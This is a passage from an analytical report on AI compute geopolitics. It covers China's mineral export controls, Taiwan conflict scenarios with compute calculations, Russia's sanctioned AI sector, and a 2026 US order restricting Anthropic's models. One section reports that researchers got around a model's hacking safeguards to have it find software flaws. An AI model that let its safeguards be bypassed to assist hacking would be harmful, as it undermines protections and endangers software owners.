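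For AI hardware, this evidence suggests that toolmakers and server makers would learn to use less of a scarce material before anyone replaced China as the supplier. That gives China a reason to use its controls sparingly, because each shortage leads customers to reduce how much they need.

### Have the minerals bought relief from chip controls?

Many accounts treat the mineral controls mainly as bargaining power. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* argues that Beijing used its licences to extract concessions and that Washington had to negotiate for access it once took for granted. If that is right, American chip rules should have become looser when China restricted minerals, and some did:

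- Chip-design software. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the three main suppliers that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after talks in London in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.
- The H20. Washington allowed sales of this Nvidia chip again in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of the deal over magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress a month earlier that there was no exchange of AI chips for rare earths.
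- The rule on affiliates of listed companies. The United States agreed to pause it as part of the Busan deal, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, in *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.
- New names on the export control lists. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company since October 2025, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

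The clearest exchange of restrictions began with the American affiliates rule. China expanded its controls ten days after the rule appeared, and the two governments paused both measures in November 2025. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American pause to January 10, 2027, the day China's pause on its October measures also ends. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that both governments announced extensions after a video call that week.

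The H20 sales are weaker evidence that China's mineral controls won concessions, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales and had unsold chips. The agreements also covered tariffs and port fees, so nobody can tell how much China obtained with minerals alone. President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales fits this explanation poorly, because the US government asked for a 25% fee and China then held many of the chips back.

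The United States kept its most important controls, which bar China from getting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the best chipmaking machines and HBM. On November 16, 2026, a week after both sides had extended their pauses, Washington announced the rule against renting chips to Chinese firms. According to IANS, supporters of a tougher China policy feared that Trump would bargain the rule away when he met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. The meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), and the rule took effect. On November 24, China nevertheless extended its pause on the gallium ban.

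The mineral controls have apparently led Washington to drop or delay some additions to its chip controls, and perhaps to reopen sales of one weak chip. They have not removed the central restrictions or prevented a large new one. But extending the pauses by only two months preserves the threat, and the rental rule could still become part of a deal in January.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, told the Global Times that the controls serve mainly to protect national security. The ban on sales to American military users supports this view, since China has kept it through every truce. The controls can serve this purpose and also give China leverage. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, argues that even generous supplies to Europe leave China with leverage it can use later, because it suspended its system of controls without abolishing it.

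### Who would lose more, and when

Chinese limits on sales only to the United States do little to stop AI chip production, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make nearly all AI chips. To slow American AI much, China would have to stop supplying Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands too, or enforce its suspended rule on foreign-made goods against them.

Stocks would protect most chipmakers for the first few months of such a cutoff. The worst period would come after the stocks ran out and before new refineries opened, perhaps from about six months to several years after the start. New calculations from Gan's takeoff equation show that if all deliveries of new chips stopped for the first six months of an 18-month takeoff and nobody ever made up the missing chips, the actor would finish the takeoff about 1.6 months late. If deliveries stopped for a year, the delay would be about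 3.8 months, and the United States would lose about half of a seven-month lead if China's own supply continued. These are extreme cases, since even a severe mineral shortage would probably reduce chip production rather than end it.

A worldwide chip shortage would reduce Chinese firms' supply too, because Huawei still needs foreign memory and Chinese firms rent or smuggle many foreign chips. But if China cut off mineral exports for a year or two, American developers would probably lose more, because they buy most of the chips that the affected factories make, while Huawei and SMIC would still have Chinese minerals.

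China would lose very little export income from a full cutoff. The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025. China's larger loss would come later, when governments whose chip factories had run short paid for refineries at almost any price and kept them open afterwards, as Japan did with Lynas. After five or ten years, China could have much less control over the supply of these materials. A government that expected the AI competition to be decided within two years might accept that loss, while one that expected a long competition would have good reason to keep threatening a full cutoff without carrying it out.

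## What a conflict over Taiwan would do to each side's compute

A conflict over Taiwan would cause the United States to lose much more new compute than China, because nearly all the AI chips that American developers buy are made in Taiwan. But the United States already has about eleven times as much compute installed as China, and Huawei makes only 4% as much as Nvidia currently does. The United States would therefore probably still have more compute than China after three years, even if its supply of new chips stopped completely. The main exception is a settlement that gives China most of TSMC's output, which could put China ahead in a little over two years.

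### What each side gets from Taiwan

TSMC's Taiwanese factories also made nearly all of China's AI chips until recently, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*. Huawei used a front company to obtain enough TSMC dies for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, but Chinese developers still depend on Taiwan indirectly because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips they import, smuggle or rent abroad.

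The table shows what each side could use if Taiwan produced nothing.

| Step | United States and its suppliers | China |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC and Intel in Arizona, Samsung in South Korea and Texas | SMIC, with older machines |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Intel and Samsung | Domestic firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, XMC and what remains of a foreign stockpile |
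| Server assembly | Factories in the United States and Mexico, many of them Taiwanese-owned | Domestic factories |

Server assembly would be the easiest part to replace. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble most of the world's AI servers, but they already do some of this work in North America, and an assembly line takes far less time to set up than a chip factory.

### Chip production outside Taiwan

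TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, including the dies for Nvidia's Blackwells. Its capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TSMC is installing equipment in a second factory, which should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's report on the company's October 2026 investor call, *台积电法说会*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment for a third factory is due to arrive in September 2027 and that TSMC has begun preparing the site for a fourth.

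In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, raising its planned investment there to $265 billion. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives no firm schedule for the new money. Most of TSMC's capacity will stay in Taiwan, because over the next several years the company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging factories there and only five or six abroad. A factory in Japan should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028, and the one in Germany will make older kinds of chips for cars and industry.

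Intel's newest Arizona factory can probably process about 40,000 wafers a month once it is fully running. Nvidia could not simply send its current designs there, because engineers design each chip for one company's manufacturing process. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that changing chipmakers takes about five years. He was answering a question about competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. A wartime government could probably speed up the change.

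### Packaging is the weaker link

TSMC packages Nvidia's chips with a method called CoWoS. When Nvidia began making Blackwell dies in Arizona, all of TSMC's CoWoS lines were in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to send the dies across the Pacific for packaging, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. TSMC has 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan. Its first packaging plant in Arizona will use a different method, and the market research firm TrendForce cites a report that only parts of the Arizona site may be operating before 2029.

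The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that will probably open in 2027 or 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that TSMC and Amkor agreed in June 2026 to expand packaging and testing in the United States. Intel offers its own packaging method, EMIB-T, which TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed because a shortage of packaging was already limiting the growth of TSMC's customers. But Wei said in October that he believed only TSMC was mass-producing the largest packages, which are five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once.

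### How much American supply would have to survive

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at about 880,000 H100 equivalents, which is 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. The American side would therefore still add more compute than Huawei if about 4% of Nvidia's production survived. Counting all Chinese chip companies raises this threshold to about 5%.

The Arizona factory could make enough dies to match Huawei. A Blackwell B200 contains two dies and, by IFP's figures, is worth about 2.3 H100e. If about 60 dies fit on a wafer and half of them work, a factory would need roughly 2,200 wafers a month. TSMC planned for 20,000 wafers a month when it announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, though Apple and other customers also use that capacity.

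It is less certain that anyone could package the chips. SemiMedia (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging in 2026, with TSMC supplying about 510,000 and Amkor and ASE about 80,000. Four percent of Nvidia's total is about 24,000 wafers, less than a third of what Amkor and ASE would supply. But part of their work was for simpler products, such as car chips, and ASE's main factories are in Taiwan. The American side might therefore not reach the threshold in the first year of a conflict, but it probably would once Amkor's Arizona plant was running.

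China's chip output could fall as well. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, but SMIC still buys essential chemicals and materials abroad. Huawei also needs foreign memory for over 40% of the compute it makes in 2026.

### A worked example: when would the stocks cross?

The following example is a new calculation, not a published forecast. It starts in January 2027 and assumes that the American side gets no new chips from then on.

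About 20 million H100e existed at the end of 2025. If 72% of those are in the United States, and 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output joins them, the American stock is about 31.0 million. China had about 1.8 million within its borders at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output raises that to 2.7 million. Suppose Huawei makes another 880,000 in the first year of the conflict and then doubles its output every year. After n years, China's stock in millions of H100e is

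2.7 + 0.88 × (2^n − 1)

| Years after the start | Huawei's output that year | Chinese stock | American stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.7 million | 31.0 million |
| 1 | 0.9 million | 3.6 million | 31.0 million |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 5.3 million | 31.0 million |
| 3 | 3.5 million | 8.8 million | 31.0 million |
| 4 | 7.0 million | 15.9 million | 31.0 million |
| 5 | 14.1 million | 30.0 million | 31.0 million |

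The stocks cross about two weeks into the sixth year. Nearly half of China's stock at that point comes from the fifth year, so the result depends heavily on whether Huawei can keep doubling. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Stocks cross after |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years |
| Huawei's output doubles in the first year too | 4.1 years |
| Huawei loses its foreign memory and starts from 0.5 million | 5.8 years |
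| Huawei's output grows by 50% a year | 7.0 years |
| The American stock starts at 48 million, as recent growth in the world's stock would imply | 5.6 years |
| A tenth of Nvidia's output survives but does not grow | 5.5 years |

If a tenth of Nvidia's output survived but never grew, China would overtake the US only about six months later than if none survived. If that tenth doubled every year, China would never catch up. The growth of American production after the first year therefore matters more than how much survives the first month.

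Doubling every year is an optimistic assumption for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese memory, compared with 1.8 million in the example. If Huawei's output stayed at 1 million a year, China would need about 28 years to catch up. But Huawei made more chips in 2025 than most analysts had expected.

The example leaves out several things:

- The roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad. They would probably lose these in a conflict, and counting them would bring the crossing forward by only a few weeks.
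- Chips by Google, Amazon and AMD, and those in allied countries. These would raise the American total.
- Wear and age. After five years without deliveries, nearly every American chip would be older than the 3.9 years after which leading chips have usually dropped out of frontier training. Developers with no replacements would keep using them, but some would fail.
- Attacks on data centres or on Chinese chip factories.

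Gan's takeoff equation suggests that if China overtook the United States in compute after five years, this would be too late to decide a takeoff that began with the conflict. The United States would finish that takeoff in about 32 months instead of 18, and China in about 60. If the takeoff began three years into the conflict and the United States still had no new chips, it would again take about 32 months, but China would take only about 36. Both results assume that the countries start with equally good models and do not copy each other. Copying would help China more, because it is behind.

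### Five ways a conflict could develop

The next table gives a rough judgement of which country would have more installed compute in each case. Both countries would keep the chips in their own data centres unless fighting reached them.

| Case | Who loses new chips | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Mainly the United States, until it ends | United States | United States | United States, unless the blockade lasts for years |
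| Factories destroyed | Mainly the United States, for years | United States | United States | United States if it rebuilds, otherwise about even |
| Factories captured without foreign support | Mainly the United States | United States | United States | Uncertain |
| Settlement giving China access | The United States loses what China gains | United States | China, if it gets about three quarters of the output | The same |
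| Long crisis without fighting | Neither loses much | United States | United States | United States |

#### A blockade

Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so a complete blockade could stop its chip factories within weeks, even if planes still flew some finished chips out. The factories would survive, so TSMC could restart them when fuel and chemicals arrived. It would then need time to refill its production lines, since it normally holds more than 80 days of finished and unfinished stock.

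A year without chip deliveries at the start of a takeoff, like a year-long mineral cutoff, would cut the United States' seven-month lead in models by about half. China would also lose smuggled and licensed Nvidia chips, and the United States would have a strong reason to stop it from renting chips abroad. Once the blockade ended, Nvidia would produce more than twice as much in a month as Huawei does in a year, so the American advantage in compute would soon grow again.

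#### Destroyed factories

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that Chinese missiles could easily destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan without an invasion. It recommends keeping China dependent on TSMC so that China too would lose from such an attack.

Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which the world's chip production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. TSMC took about three and a half years to build its first Arizona factory and bring it into volume production, even with help from experienced staff in Taiwan, so 20 months looks optimistic for new factories. Existing factories could add equipment sooner. Fifteen years seems far too long for AI chips, because governments and buyers would give them priority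 over chips for phones and cars.

Collins and Erickson (2024) warn in *Annexation of Taiwan* that fighting or an embargo would probably disrupt chip supplies much more than the worst phase of the pandemic did. The inferior chips used as replacements would also use far more electricity, which gives China an advantage because it has more spare power than the United States.

#### Factories captured but cut off from foreign tools

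If China captured Taiwan's chip factories undamaged, it would gain the machines that export controls have denied it. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, cite an estimate that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines. But the machines need constant attention from skilled technicians, and the factories need foreign parts and chemicals.

Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, because doing so would damage its economy and morale and would probably not deter an invasion. They consider quiet sabotage more credible, since a small fault in the equipment or in the photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, can ruin production. They think key engineers are unlikely to be evacuated, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable ones and get them out in time.

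Capturing logic factories would also not solve China's memory shortage. Huawei already has more logic capacity than it has memory to match, and this case arises only if South Korea stops supplying China. So at first, China might not be able to turn many wafers from those factories into good AI chips.

The long-term effects are harder to judge. Yadav and Reason doubt that other countries could keep up sanctions that also hurt their own economies. If suppliers returned after two or three years, even 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output would double what Huawei makes now.

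#### A settlement that gives China access

*Taiwan war timelines* describes a blockade, or the seizure of some outlying islands, that ends in a bargain. As part of it, the United States might loosen its export controls, or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. Collins and Erickson examine a harsher version, in which China uses threats and limited force to annex Taiwan and takes over much of its industry intact.

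The factories keep working in this case, so every chip China gains is one American buyers lose. Suppose Nvidia's output stays at its 2026 level of 23 million H100e a year and Huawei's stays at 880,000. If China got a quarter of the Nvidia-class chips, the United States would have about three times as much compute as China after five years, down from eleven times as much at the start. If China got half, the United States would have about 1.4 times as much. If China got three quarters, it would overtake the United States after about two years and four months. These calculations are also new and count every remaining chip as American.

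A settlement would therefore threaten the American lead more than the destruction of TSMC would, although it would damage the world economy much less. If the settlement let China buy freely from South Korea, it would also end China's memory shortage.

#### A long crisis without fighting

Years of military exercises and ship inspections could raise costs and delay some deliveries without stopping them. American buyers would stockpile chips and pay more for production elsewhere. Washington would probably tighten its controls on China, so China could lose a larger share of its chip supply than the United States would.

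The crisis would also reduce American dependence on Taiwan over time. The second Arizona factory and Amkor's plant should both be open by the end of 2028 if they keep to schedule. A war that began after several years of crisis would therefore harm American compute less than the same war in 2027.

### Who would fall behind?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that losing Taiwan could let China catch up or pull ahead. They think American models are only narrowly better, largely because of superior chips from Taiwan, and they do not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Their argument is strong on the supply of new chips, but they give little weight to the compute the United States already has. The American lead in models could still shrink faster than the lead in compute,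 because Chinese developers are only months behind and can copy American methods.

The United States could also lose its lead in a simulation from the forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* The simulation uses two fictional developers from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and the American one has nearly nine times the compute of its Chinese rival. An invasion cuts the American firm's supply of new chips 18-fold, but the government multiplies the firm's compute by 2.5 by giving it the chips of its domestic competitors. If progress is proportional to compute and the invasion comes in November 2026, the Chinese firm catches up in total computation about two years later. If progress rises only with the square root of compute, as in Gan's calibration, the American firm keeps its lead, but the theft of its best model would reduce that lead to eight months.

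The post's proposed invasion dates have passed, but its code has a larger problem. The post assumes that both countries have to rely on domestic chips, yet the code cuts only the American firm's supply and lets Chinese compute keep growing fivefold every year. Huawei has no clear source of memory for such growth. The fivefold rate largely explains why the Chinese firm catches up in about two years, compared with five in the doubling example.

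The opposing argument is that China would fall further behind, because a war would end its access to foreign chips while its own were still uncompetitive. This argument was stronger before October 2022, when Chinese firms could buy advanced chips made by TSMC much as American firms did. They now have less to lose, but rented and smuggled chips still make up about half of the compute available to them, so they would lose much more compute in a war than one would expect from Huawei's production figures.

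*Taiwan war timelines* takes a position between these two. Its anonymous author suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage, but is unsure and thinks the balance depends on how quickly each country expands domestic production. The worked example supports this view for a war that lasts several years, though existing stocks matter more in the first two or three years.

### A war that starts for other reasons

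*Taiwan war timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan could easily come before either side's government takes advanced AI seriously, whereas many AI forecasts treat such a conflict as a consequence of the AI race. China has political reasons to want Taiwan, and its military is supposed to be ready for an invasion by 2027. When the post appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the probability of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought the first figure was a little high. By then, some forecasters had moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s, though readers pointed out that others still expected it sooner.

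The argument has weakened since then, at least for Washington. In 2026 American officials delayed the release of new models over hacking fears and restricted renting chips to Chinese firms. But a government that worries about AI can still go to war for unrelated reasons.

The motive for a war could affect which of the five cases follows. If neither side is fighting over AI, China's own chip factories are more likely to escape attack, and Huawei could continue to grow. American negotiators might also give up access to TSMC because they did not understand its value. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the war, chip factories and data centres would probably be attacked, according to the post. Such attacks would destroy installed compute, and the United States has much more of it than China.

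## Countries cut off from chips or models

The United States and China would lose a great deal of compute in a war over Taiwan, but both would keep some chip factories and large stocks of chips. Most countries have neither and import their chips, and often their best AI models, so a foreign government can cut them off from both. Russia lost most of its chip supply after 2022. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from users everywhere, including in allied countries.

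### What Russia lost and what still arrives

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States banned semiconductor sales to Russia, including some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan imposed their own bans. Nvidia stopped supplying Russia almost immediately, according to RFE/RL (2025). Taiwan's rules cover any chip that runs faster than 25 megahertz, which includes almost all modern processors (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

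Russia could not fall back on its own chips, because TSMC manufactured the best Russian designs. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished processors remained in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Moscow considered moving production to SMIC and another Chinese manufacturer, but both feared American sanctions. Russian chipmakers now hope to make 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030, 19 years after TSMC began mass-producing them.

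A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, republished in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russia's imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their prewar level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of them, up from 22% in 2021. If both figures cover the same goods and use 2021 as the baseline, supplies from China and Hong Kong still fell by about a third, from about $22 to $15 for every $100 of chips Russia imported before the war, so they did not replace the lost Western supply. Trade data also miss some shipments through third countries.

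Those shipments seem to be shrinking. Russian companies smuggled in thousands of AI servers in 2024 but only dozens in 2026, according to *Novaya Gazeta Europe* figures cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Nvidia can reportedly use network delays to work out which country a chip is in and block chips in Russia. The Russian bank VTB began installing Chinese AI chips in March 2026, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, and state-controlled Sberbank (Sber) wants some for its GigaChat model. But Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first, and Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

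### Russia's chips and researchers

There is no reliable public count of Russia's AI chips. An insider told RFE/RL that Sber had gathered about 9,000 GPUs since the invasion, while Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024. Even if all 9,000 were H100s, they would make up about 0.05% of the world total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents reported in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. More optimistically, an economist in Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026) says Russia has as many domestic cloud clusters with AI chips as Japan and Singapore, but that count doesn't reflect the clusters' size.

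Russia is also short of electricity. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres, and in November 2026 President Putin named a lack of power as an obstacle to Russian AI, Reuters reported.

It is unclear how many AI researchers remain in Russia. Russian officials cited by To Vima said that at least 100,000 IT specialists emigrated in 2022 and stayed abroad. One former Russian technology worker estimated that 70 to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers had left, but that is a personal impression.

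### Russian models before and after the sanctions

Russia was not a leader in AI before the war. Its researchers published fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019, compared with over 2,000 from the United States, according to Fortune (2022). But its companies could build large models themselves. Sber released an image generator in November 2021, ten months after OpenAI announced DALL-E. In June 2022, two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, Russia's main search company, Yandex, published a language model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained on 800 Nvidia chips.

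By 2026 most major Russian models were adaptations of Chinese ones. *Novaya Gazeta Europe* tested five and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Yandex's documentation, starting from Qwen's parameters makes training about ten times faster. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on a Russian-language site where users compare models.

Sber released GigaChat 4 on November 26, 2026. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model has 708 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token. It divides its work among 256 specialised parts and one shared part, the same arrangement as in DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips in under two months, so Sber's reported stock of chips would be enough for a run of that size. The Russia Program's view that Russian companies cannot train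 large models from scratch therefore seems too pessimistic.

By this rough measure, Russian developers were one or two years behind American ones around 2022 and are now about two years behind Chinese ones. Data and training methods also matter, so models with similar designs may still differ in quality.

Sanctions explain only part of Russia's lag in AI. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) agrees that the war, sanctions and emigration widened Russia's technological gap, but puts more weight on weak property rights and the lack of political competition and independent courts. For example, Iran's technology companies grew under sanctions in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them. Yandex's founder set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and it won a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI compute. Nebius escaped both the sanctions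 and the Russian state, so we can't tell from its success which did more harm.

### The American order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic three letters:

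- June 12: Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even an employee in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that foreign military intelligence might use. The letter named China and Russia as concerns, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.
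- June 26: Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter, which applied only to Mythos.
- June 30: Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

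The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in lifting the order, but the government's review was also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision, S&P Global reported.

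The United States had never before applied export controls to the use of a running model. Lutnick aimed the order at foreigners, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off Americans too. The disruption began to hit other countries harder on June 26, when selected American organisations regained access to Mythos. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The 18-day interruption was too short to change any country's position much, but it showed that the US government could cut off its allies within hours.

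### How allies responded

French President Emmanuel Macron was hosting the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, the following week. He welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the G7 leaders discussed giving allies access through trusted partners.

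The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, compared the order to a "kill switch" in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and warned that running American services in French data centres would not prevent another cutoff. It wanted European governments to favour European suppliers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the summit that democracies should produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the best. However, European cloud alternatives cost up to 40% more, according to an executive quoted in eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions*.

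### Europe and the United Arab Emirates

Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The European Union plans four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer than the 550,000 chips already at SpaceX's Colossus 2, based on figures in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Europe would still import the chips and pay about twice the American price for industrial electricity.

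By these estimates, the United States has about 14 times as much compute as Europe. In Gan's takeoff equation, that disadvantage would delay Europe by about 18 months. This new calculation treats Europe's compute as a single pool and leaves out copying and any American head start. Copying would shorten the delay, but European governments would struggle to pool the compute because American companies own some of it.

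The United Arab Emirates has chosen to work closely with Washington. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has published its own Falcon models. It also has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt data centre campus, in return for which it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. The campus could give the UAE far more compute than it could get alone, but Washington could still cut off the supply of chips.

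### Align, build or adopt Chinese models

Most countries have three broad options, and they can combine them. The costs below come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Choice | Approximate cost | Main benefit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align with the United States | Normal prices plus political conditions | The best models, while relations hold | Washington can withdraw access |
| Build a frontier model | $1–3 billion for each model by late 2027, and $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | More control over development | Dependence on foreign chips, and probably a weaker model |
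| Run open Chinese models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for essential services | No government can switch off a downloaded model | China may stop publishing its best models |

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running open models for essential services while negotiating guaranteed access to better ones. This looks sensible for most countries, because much everyday work does not need a frontier model. They also cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those have an American one. Building a national data centre often just shifts a country's dependence from one American company to another.

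The US government could also make Chinese models harder to use. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and 179 founders and companies objected. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a separate statement defending open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case. A country that had already downloaded a model could keep using it, but the model would soon be out of date.

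### Falling behind as a developer and as a user

Cutoffs can greatly widen the gap in compute. If a country's stock stayed the same for three years while the world's kept growing at its recent rate, the country's share would fall to about one thirty-sixth of what it was. The United States and China already held the top two places, and neither the Russian sanctions nor the order on Anthropic's models threatened that. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a ranking in which all of the top 50 models come from those two countries.

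The gap grows much less for people who only use AI. A country that lost access to American models in July 2026 could have switched to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was roughly six weeks to five months behind the best public American models. Russian businesses already rely heavily on Chinese models. In the first half of 2026, Qwen and DeepSeek handled about 35% of the tokens on Yandex's business platform, and Yandex's own models handled 54%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). If all of Yandex's models started from Qwen, models of Chinese origin handled nearly 89% of the tokens. Russia also adapts Western and Chinese open models for military use, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

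Countries cut off from models can fall further behind when a developer never releases a model widely. Chinese developers were on course to take nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, so a country without access to it could be that far behind in cyber defence. Users in these countries would also quickly fall further behind if China stopped publishing its best models.

### Do cutoffs push countries towards China?

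Russia moved towards China, but it had few alternatives, and Chinese models were cheaper and easier to pay for. China gained influence in Russia while sending it fewer chips than before the war. Sber now hopes to sell AI systems to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. Buyers worried about American control could then depend on Russia for the service and on China for some of the technology.

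The evidence is much weaker for American allies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order on Anthropic's models led European and Asian customers to look for other suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI. Neither source measures a change in use, and France first responded by asking for access to American models and funding French companies.

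Satellite navigation offers a precedent for that response. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though Russia already had one. Galileo began service only in 2016, but it remains useful years later. An AI model can fall behind within months, so a country that began building its own after a cutoff would need a steady supply of new chips, most of which the United States can block.

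## How shortages concentrate compute in fewer firms

A country's share of the world's compute does not settle who leads in AI, because many firms divide that share between them. A frontier model usually comes from one project, so the lead depends more on how much compute the largest project has:

largest project's share of world compute = country's share × fraction of the country's compute that the project holds

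A shortage can reduce the total compute in a country that loses supply. It often also concentrates compute in fewer firms, because those with contracts, money or government backing keep getting chips while others go without.

### How pooling can offset a smaller total

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses estimates for 2024 in which the United States has 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China has 15%. Google has about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China starts moving compute into a single national project in 2026 and gives it two-thirds of the country's share, or 10% of the world's compute. That project would have at least as much compute as most American firms, though less than Google. The United States would have five times as much compute as China, but the largest American project would have only 1.5 times as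 much as the largest Chinese one.

Gan's takeoff equation suggests that a laboratory with 1% of the world's compute would finish the takeoff about 18 months after one with 15%. A pooled project with 10% would finish a little over two months after the laboratory with 15%. These new calculations again leave out copying and any head start. The AI Futures Project still expects a modest American lead in compute, because it thinks the leading American firm will have 15 to 20% of the world's total by 2027.

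### The same calculation with 2026 data

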